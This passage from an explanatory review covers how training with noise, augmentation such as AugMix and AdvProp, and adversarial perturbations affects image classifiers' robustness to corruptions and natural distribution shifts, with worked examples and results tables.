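A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the opposite result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all the corruptions they could implement except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise was 93%, up from 68% with ordinary training, and accuracy improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions tested this way. The severity of the corruptions may explain the difference between the two results, since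 Rusak and colleagues note that their own noise was much weaker than that of Geirhos and colleagues.

### The frequency account

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail. Most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail and leaves the broad structure visible.

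Yin and colleagues argue that training on Gaussian noise teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, and that adversarial training has a similar effect. This should help against corruptions that mostly affect high frequencies, such as noise and many kinds of blur, but hurt when fog or a change in contrast alters the low frequencies the network now depends on.

Fine detail can help ordinary networks classify images. Yin and colleagues removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs. People could hardly see anything in the resulting images, but a network trained and tested on them was still more than 50% accurate.

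The table gives percent accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10-C that has speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. A filter removes high frequencies from every image given to the low-pass network. AutoAugment is a set of image transformations that an algorithm chose to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
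|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 86 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 85 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 82 | 83 | 90 | 90 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 87 | 89 |
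| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
| Elastic | 86 | 84 | 82 | 88 | 87 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 71 |
| JPEG | 80 | 91 | 85 | 84 | 81 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on the three kinds of noise by 21 to 29 points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on glass blur but fell by 4 on motion blur. On ImageNet, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on noisy images from 45% to 70%, but lowered it from 57% to 47% on fog and from 44% to 36% on contrast.

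The low-pass filter is a good test of whether ignoring high frequencies explains the effects of noise training, because it removes fine detail without any training on noise. The filter helped with every kind of blur, hurt on fog and contrast, and raised average accuracy as much as Gaussian noise did. But it raised accuracy on shot noise by only 6 points, while noise training raised it by 24. Ignoring high frequencies therefore explains the losses on fog and contrast better than it explains the gains on noise.

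Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not always make a network more robust to that corruption. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. This lowered its accuracy on fog at every severity, and at the highest severity accuracy fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies because most of the content of photographs is at those frequencies. The pattern may also vary between networks, since Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, find that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture.

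### Well-tuned noise

Rusak and colleagues obtained much better results from Gaussian noise by tuning its strength and adding it to only half of the images in each batch. They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so it is fairer to compare accuracy on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

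The drop in accuracy on fog and contrast almost disappeared. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast. Leaving half of each batch clean probably helped, because Yin and colleagues had added noise to every image.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network trained to raise the classifier's loss. The generator produces noise for each pixel separately, so it can adjust how often large and small changes occur but cannot create patterns across pixels. The length of the noise vector is fixed. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to them. A new generator, trained from scratch, replaces the current one at regular intervals.

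This raised accuracy to 51.1% on all corruptions and 47.7% on those other than noise, where it was only 0.6 points better than training with Gaussian noise. Searching for harmful noise therefore added little beyond choosing a good strength for ordinary noise. A second version, whose generator could produce patterns up to three pixels wide, did better on snow, which its noise resembles.

Existing adversarially trained networks did badly in the same tests. One based on ResNet-152 was 35.0% accurate on ImageNet-C, compared with 45.0% for an ordinary ResNet-152. The gap was larger on fog (4.6% against 49.1%) and contrast (9.3% against 42.8%).

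### Adversarial training with a small budget

The usual limits on perturbation size in adversarial training are chosen to defend against attacks and may be too large for ordinary corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) therefore varied the limit in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. A ResNet-18 trained with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value was 73.8% accurate on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the 74.6% of ordinary training. With a limit of 1/255, it reached 82.7%.

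Limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation worked slightly better. These are the accuracies for some of the budgets they tried:

| Test images | Budget 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
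| Average of the 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy was highest at a budget of 0.1. Most of the corruptions change an image by a Euclidean length between 2 and 10, so the benefit extends to changes much larger than those used in training. But accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest budget and kept falling as the budget grew. A small budget reduces the trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe, but does not remove it.

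Kireev and colleagues also found a reason why training with Gaussian noise sometimes works poorly. In an image with thousands of pixel values, Gaussian noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same length. A network trained only on noisy images can overfit to that length and do worse on images with less noise. Adding noise to only half of each batch, as Rusak and colleagues did, reduced this problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

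Training with Gaussian noise on half the images scored higher than the 83.4% for adversarial training, but the test includes Gaussian noise. Over the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the published accuracies average 80.1% for ordinary training, 83.8% for adversarial training and 83.9% for Gaussian noise on half the images. In this comparison, computing the perturbations had no advantage over drawing them at random. A direct penalty on the slope of the loss averaged only 78.3% over all 15 corruptions, so neither method worked merely by flattening the network's response, the explanation that Bishop's derivation might suggest.

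A small perturbation budget helped much less on larger photographs. On 100 classes from ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to at most 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch raised it to 55.2%, but some of that gain came from the noise corruptions, and clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

Kireev and colleagues chose their settings using the test corruptions, as they note earlier papers did, including that of Rusak and colleagues. This resembles the "oracle" rule in DomainBed. When Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets again using the four extra corruptions, the results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the extra corruptions closely resemble the test ones.

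### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, sought robustness through variety instead of noise. Their method builds each training image from a mixture of simple transformations:

1. Choose one to three operations at random and apply them in sequence to a copy of the image. There are nine operations, such as rotating, shifting, solarising (inverting bright pixels), posterising (using fewer brightness levels) and equalising the spread of brightness.
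2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second altered version.

A long sequence of operations can make an object unrecognisable, in which case the label copied from the original image is wrong. Averaging the images produced by several short sequences and blending in the original adds variety while usually keeping the object recognisable.

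The network predicts class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the altered versions. The loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises disagreement between the three predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on two of the images and 0.6 on the third. The penalty is then $0.06\lambda$. If all three predictions agree, it is zero, whether they are right or wrong. Only the first term uses the label.

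On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, while the clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. (The baseline differs from the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for the same architecture, which gives an idea of how much the score depends on the details of training and testing.)

A test on CIFAR-10-C measured the effect of each component. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with a random sequence of operations. Adding the consistency penalty to the random sequence lowered the error to 14.7%, adding mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of transformations.

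Combining AugMix with adversarial training can also improve robustness. Kireev and colleagues added small adversarial perturbations to the network's inputs and internal features, which raised the accuracy of AugMix on corrupted images from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes.

### Gains follow similarity

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes in contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. But other operations can have similar effects. Averaging shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred, and equalising the spread of brightness changes its contrast. AugMix's two largest reductions in corruption error on ImageNet-C were 21 points on contrast and 18 on motion blur.

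Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this idea in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They represented each transformation by the average change it causes in an ordinary network's internal features over 100 images. They drew 100,000 random samples from an augmentation scheme and measured the distance from the average corruption to the nearest sample.

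Distance was measured to the nearest training sample because a few similar examples are enough to keep error low. In one experiment, training used a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. The average distance between training and test images would not have reflected this, since it grew steadily as the share of images with impulse noise fell.

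Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 using each of the 512 subsets of the nine AugMix operations. Smaller distances were associated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, possibly because the features do not capture it well.

Variety could explain part of this correlation, because a scheme with more operations is more likely to produce a sample close to any given corruption. It less easily explains their comparisons of individual operations. Geometric operations, such as shifts, clearly improved accuracy on motion blur, while colour operations did not. Adding solarisation brought the training images closer to impulse noise, which also inserts bright pixels, but hardly changed their distance to motion blur.

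They also built a second benchmark from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, although some still beat ordinary training. These schemes had therefore gained some general robustness, but less than their ImageNet-C results had indicated.

### Benchmarks that resemble the training data

A benchmark is not a fair test of unforeseen shifts if the training perturbations resemble its test corruptions, even when the exact corruptions are kept out of training. ImageNet-C's rules allow training on uniform noise, for example, although three of its 15 test corruptions are also noise. Such overlaps can change how methods rank. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise scored 49.4% on the full benchmark, against 48.3% for AugMix. With the noise corruptions excluded, AugMix led by 50.4%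 to 47.1%.

Newer work still tests on corruptions similar to those used in training. *BIRD* (2025) examines whether robustness can pass from one network to another. The teachers are trained on the 15 standard corruptions, and the students are tested on the four extra ones, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur. This test can show that the students have learned to handle corruptions similar to the standard ones, but it provides little evidence about dissimilar ones. Such results would be easier to interpret if papers reported the accuracy on each test corruption and its distance to the nearest training perturbation.

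Similarity is an advantage if the developer knows what the images will be like in use. The test should then include the corruptions expected there. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to choose suitable corruptions for each field of use. The choices were consistent over ten runs, but this does not show that they match the corruptions that occur in practice.

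### Large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments were small and mostly trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 alone. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger networks were more robust, with mCE falling from 68.2% for ResNeXt-50 to 62.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101. Training on very large sets of captioned images, as in OpenAI's CLIP, can improve robustness further. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found that, among models of this type, larger transformers were the most robust overall.

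Large models still have this problem, however. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn images into features for other programs to use. They tested the models on nine kinds of common edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the features. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) likewise describes robustness to noise and altered images as a persistent challenge for such models.

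Further training can still help. Liu and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that makes the features more robust without making them less useful. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions, although the studies it cites for this date from 2018 to 2023. But fine-tuning can also weaken CLIP models' helpful tendency to rely on shape, according to a study of 84 such models cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Perturbation training probably still adds some robustness to large pretrained models, but there is much less evidence for this than for small networks, and the gain may be smaller where pretraining has already covered similar images.

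Accuracy alone can also hide the effect of a corruption. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 types of corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly because models switched unstably from wrong answers to right ones, while their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were correct. The researchers chose images on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so the results cannot show how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

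## Whether adversarial training helps under natural shifts

Adversarial training might improve or worsen a network's performance under natural shifts, such as a new camera or setting. It could help if having to classify perturbed inputs teaches the network features that hold everywhere. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that adversarial training produces smoother decision boundaries, which are less sensitive to changes in the input, and that this improves performance on shifted data. But adversarial training could also do harm if it discards useful but fragile signals and the network compensates by relying more on spurious features.

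### Two features that agree in training

A small example shows how either could happen. Suppose the label $y$ equals a core feature $x_1$, and a spurious feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data. The predictor $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ then fits every training example as long as $w_1+w_2=1$.

An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$. Such a perturbation can change the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, which is $\varepsilon$ for the weights $(1,0)$ but only $0.71\varepsilon$ for $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Adversarial training therefore favours splitting the weight between the two features. If $x_2$ flips sign at test time, the split weights predict $\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_1=0$ for every input, while the weights $(1,0)$ would still give the right answer.

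An L∞ budget lets each feature change by up to $\varepsilon$ separately, so the prediction can change by at most $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. This maximum is the same for all non-negative weights that add up to 1. When the features have different scales, however, weights that fit the training data equally well can have different maximums. If $x_2=2x_1$ in training, the weights $(0,\tfrac12)$ fit as perfectly as $(1,0)$ but halve the effect of the worst perturbation. Adversarial training then favours $(0,\tfrac12)$, which ignores the core feature $x_1$. If the core feature has the larger scale, training with the same budget favours $(1,0)$.

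| Spurious feature in training | Budget | Favoured weights | Prediction for $x_1=1$ after $x_2$ flips sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=x_1$ | L2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| $x_2=x_1$ | L∞ | no preference | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| $x_2=2x_1$ | L2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| $x_2=2x_1$ | L∞ | (0, 0.5) | −1 |
| $x_2=\tfrac12x_1$ | L2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| $x_2=\tfrac12x_1$ | L∞ | (1, 0) | 1 |

When $x_2$ is an exact copy, all these perfect fits have the same ERM loss, and gradient descent on that loss from zero weights would also end at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The example therefore does not yet show that adversarial training does worse than ERM. We need an imperfect copy to compare the two methods.

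### The worst-case loss of a linear predictor

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derive a formula that covers this case. If a linear predictor with weights $w$ has an error of $e$ on an unperturbed input, the worst perturbation raises the squared error to $(|e|+\varepsilon\|w\|_q)^2$. The norm $\|w\|_q$ depends on the budget. It is the Euclidean length of the weights for an L2 budget, the sum of their absolute values for L∞, and the largest absolute value for L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. When the data are Gaussian and the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|e|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\approx0.8\sigma$, so the expected worst-case loss is

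$$\sigma^2+1.6\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\|w\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2.$$

Now let $x_1$ have variance 1, and let $x_2$ be $x_1$ plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. With unlimited data, ERM chooses $(1,0)$, which has no error. Under an L2 budget of 0.2, those weights have a worst-case loss of 0.040, while $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has a loss of 0.034 despite its errors on clean inputs. So adversarial training relies on the spurious feature $x_2$, which ERM would ignore. This happens only above a budget of about 0.08, below which $(1,0)$ is still the best choice. Under an L∞ budget of 0.2, $(1,0)$ is the better of the two, with a loss of 0.040 against 0.059.

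Moayeri and colleagues proved a theorem that gives only the form of the loss, then compared budgets by minimising that loss numerically for particular cases. They present the finding that L1 and L2 budgets increase reliance on spurious features as a theoretical result, but it comes from the numerical work. In an example with two core and three spurious features, larger L1 and L2 budgets shifted more weight to the spurious features. An L∞ budget did so only after the researchers increased the scale of the spurious features. When they then broke the spurious correlation, predictors that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than predictors restricted to the core ones.

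They explain the result as a game between the predictor and an attacker. If the predictor uses only core features, an attacker with an L1 or L2 budget can use all of it on those features. Putting some weight on spurious features forces the attacker to divide the budget. An L∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can perturb additional features without perturbing the core ones less, and spreading the weight gives no protection. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs and that data are unlimited. In a photograph the two kinds of feature can overlap, for example when the colour of the object itself is spurious.

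### Backgrounds in photographs

To test this on images, Moayeri and colleagues used 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half with L2 budgets and half with L∞ budgets. The networks came from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who had trained them for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from other pictures of the same class or from random classes. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of background measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained on L2 perturbations had a larger gap than their ordinarily trained counterparts, but only five of the ten trained on L∞ perturbations did. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

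The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where the researchers trained only a new final layer on each network's fixed features. Moving birds to the unusual background hurt all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks more than it hurt the ordinary ones. This fits the two-feature example, in which an L∞ budget can favour either feature depending on scale. But in further tests, some L∞ networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain.

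They also compared accuracy on ImageNet-C with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. All the networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller share on ObjectNet than the others did. The researchers conclude that adversarial training does harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

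That conclusion is too strong. The ImageNet-C figures leave out the weather corruptions, including fog, on which adversarially trained networks have done very badly in other tests. Dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ordinary accuracy is also a weak way to control for the loss of ordinary accuracy, which fell from 76% to 56% for the ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget. A normally trained network with 56% accuracy might also keep a smaller share of that accuracy on ObjectNet. The experiments with pasted backgrounds are better evidence because they change only the background.

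Spurious features can improve adversarial robustness if they still predict the class at test time. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class, networks trained without adversarial perturbations became more accurate under attack, provided the test images were tinted in the same way. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. High robust accuracy on test data from the training distribution therefore does not show that a network uses core features.

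### When L∞ perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, look for conditions under which the harm disappears. They study two classes and two features with Gaussian noise. The core feature always points to the right class, while the spurious one does so for a share $\zeta$ of the training examples and half of the test examples. To keep the maths tractable, they perturb the data only once. They fit a linear classifier to the clean data, perturb every example against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data.

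They find that L∞ perturbations can improve accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious correlation is only moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes more clearly, both L∞ and L2 perturbations can do harm. L2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit in any setting.

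For example, suppose that the two classes are centred at ±3 on the core feature and ±1 on the spurious feature, that both features have unit variance, and that they nearly always agree. The best weights are then roughly in the ratio 3 to 1. An L∞ perturbation of 0.5 moves both centres towards zero by the same amount, to 2.5 and 0.5, so the adversarially trained classifier has weights in the ratio 5 to 1 and relies more on the core feature. If the centres were swapped between the features, it would rely more on the spurious one. An L2 perturbation moves each centre in proportion to its weight, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

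A moderate correlation has a similar effect. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, its average pull towards the correct class is $0.6-0.4=0.2$. A perturbation of 0.1 halves that pull, but reduces the core feature's pull of 3 by a thirtieth.

Experiments on synthetic two-dimensional data agreed with the theory, including when Wang and colleagues recomputed the perturbations at every training step. All the experiments used linear classifiers, and the main theoretical results use a perturbation budget of only one hundredth of the features' standard deviation. Wang and colleagues did not test real images because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature in a photograph separates the classes. A developer would have the same difficulty deciding whether these conditions hold.

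### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A network with higher accuracy on the standard test usually has higher accuracy on shifted images too. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks, including 78 trained without any special method for robustness. For each shift they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary network's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

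$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Relative robustness is simpler. It is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies the method to a given network.

Suppose ordinary networks with 76% standard accuracy have 60% accuracy on shifted images, and those with 66% standard accuracy have 48%. Suppose also that adversarial training lowers a network's standard accuracy from 76% to 66% and its accuracy on shifted images from 60% to 52%. Its effective robustness is +4 points, because ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy get only 48% on shifted images. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because ordinary training would have given 60%, so the developer would have been better off with ordinary training. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

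Taori and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern on video. They took frames that look alike to people and scored each network on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But for ResNet-50 networks, the average relative robustness on the same datasets was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training had a good chance of helping here, because small changes between frames somewhat resemble small adversarial perturbations.

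Adversarial training brought little or no benefit on new collections of photographs such as ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the procedure used for the ImageNet test set. The correlation between networks' robustness to adversarial perturbations and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for robustness to corruptions. Only training on much more data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such network reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

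The one clear exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-R, a network trained on PGD perturbations, with extra layers to remove noise from its features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Renditions often keep an object's shape but change its fine texture. Adversarially trained networks seem to rely less on texture, which would explain why they do better on this shift than on new photographs.

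### Does adversarial robustness itself survive a shift?

A network might also lose its resistance to attacks when the images change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this for 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained. Fifteen of their 23 dataset shifts are the standard synthetic corruptions, although they call all 23 naturalistic. The other eight are natural variants, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

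Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points under these shifts for CIFAR-10 networks trained with an L∞ budget, and by 27 points for ImageNet networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network went from 70.8% to 44.5%. For CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the four natural variants closely followed a line,

$$\text{robust accuracy after the shift}\approx0.64\times\text{robust accuracy before}-6.3,$$

in percentage points, so an improvement of 10 points on the usual test set brings about 6 on the shifted images. Extending the line to a network with perfect robust accuracy on the usual test gives 58%. Averaged with a similar line for corruptions, this gives a predicted limit of 66%, and for ImageNet the predicted limit is 43%. These limits are rough because they extrapolate far beyond any existing network. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), reports checking the prediction and concludes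 that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to this setting by fitting the line to other robust networks. This version of the measure shows which robust networks keep more of their robustness than expected, but not whether adversarial training is better than ordinary training. Under dataset shifts, extra training data raised both robust accuracy and effective robustness. More advanced augmentation also raised robust accuracy, but most kinds lowered effective robustness under these shifts.

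Their results on unperturbed images are more relevant to a developer who expects natural shifts but no attacker. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had 93.3% clean accuracy, which fell to 76.0% under the dataset shifts. A network trained for corruptions had 96.6% clean accuracy and 83.5% under the shifts, but only 1.0% robust accuracy. Corruptions make up half of the shifted score, which favours that network. Even so, a network can handle shifted images fairly well with almost no adversarial robustness.

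The benchmark also includes six kinds of attack that were not used in training. Two use a larger budget or a different norm, while the other four change colours, warp the image or limit the change by how different the images look. One CIFAR-10 network ranked 70th on the usual robustness test but third overall once the shifts and new attacks were counted, because its accuracy against the new attacks was still 46%. Choosing a network by its robustness to the training attack can therefore miss the one that is most robust to other attacks.

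### AdvProp: keeping the clean images

Most of the results so far come from networks trained to resist attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) instead use adversarial examples as extra training data to improve accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and perturbed versions of each image.

AdvProp also changes batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal activations using their average and spread over the current batch. Clean and perturbed images produce different averages, so AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each. All other layers learn from both kinds of image. At test time, the network uses only the statistics for clean images.

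The largest network in the main experiments, EfficientNet-B7, improved on every test. Its budget was small, at 4 brightness levels out of 255.

| Test | Ordinary training | Clean and perturbed, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong (accuracy) | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet: photographs with altered textures (accuracy) | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
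| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |

ImageNet-A is the only natural shift in this table, and most of the 7-point gain there may come from higher ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that among accurate networks, each additional point on ImageNet goes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. By that rule, AdvProp's extra 0.7 points on ImageNet would account for 5.6 of the 7. The rule is approximate, since training with shared statistics gained 0.6 points on ImageNet but just 2.7 on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R provides stronger evidence of robustness. An AdvProp network scored 57.8% on it, the highest accuracy in Taori and colleagues' study for a network trained without extra data, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

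Xie and colleagues also ran tests that help explain why earlier attempts failed. Training a smaller EfficientNet only on perturbed images lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. With ResNets, mixing clean and perturbed images lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points when the two shared normalisation statistics, while AdvProp, which keeps them separate, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. Earlier researchers had also used perturbation budgets of 16 brightness levels. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a budget of 1, probably because it had too little capacity to learn from both clean and strongly perturbed images.

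However, AdvProp requires a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that it performs much worse when limited to the amount of computation used in ordinary training. Some of its advantage may therefore depend on the extra computation, so a developer should compare it with other ways of using that computation, such as training a larger network.

### Reusing robust features for new tasks

Adversarially trained networks can also be a better starting point for new tasks. Salman and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets, using labelled examples from each. In some experiments they kept the features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, and in others they retrained the whole network.

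Robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets when the features were fixed. The gains were 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but between 0.1 and 7 points on the other ten. Retraining the whole network nearly removed the advantage, leaving differences that ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.

Salman and colleagues chose the budget separately for each dataset. This makes it easier for robust networks to match ordinary ones, because a network trained with a tiny budget is almost an ordinary network. The best L2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other datasets. The researchers suggest that larger budgets remove the fine details needed to tell similar classes apart. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they have little fine detail to lose. When the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to that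 size and enlarged them again, the effect of the budget became much more similar across datasets.

These results show that robust features can be useful elsewhere when new labels let the final layer learn which features matter for each task. They are not evidence that a robust classifier will work unchanged in a new setting. A hospital would need labelled scans from its own machine to benefit in this way.

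### Bird song from forest microphones

The best evidence that adversarial training helps under a natural shift comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. They tested the networks on continuous recordings from fixed microphones in seven places, with background noise and several birds singing at once. They used no labels from these places in training.

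The method extends TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction under perturbation. It uses a single gradient step to perturb a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time, and also perturbs the network's weights during training. Ordinary training already included background noise, masking and mixtures of recordings, so the comparison measures what adversarial training adds to strong augmentation.

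The score is average precision, calculated for each species and then averaged across species, with 1 being perfect. The results are for AudioProtoPNet, a network that compares sounds with learned examples of each species. The shift estimate measures how far apart the training and test recordings are in the features of a separate bird-sound network.

| Place | Estimated shift | Ordinary | Adversarial |
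|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods (New York) | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.42 |

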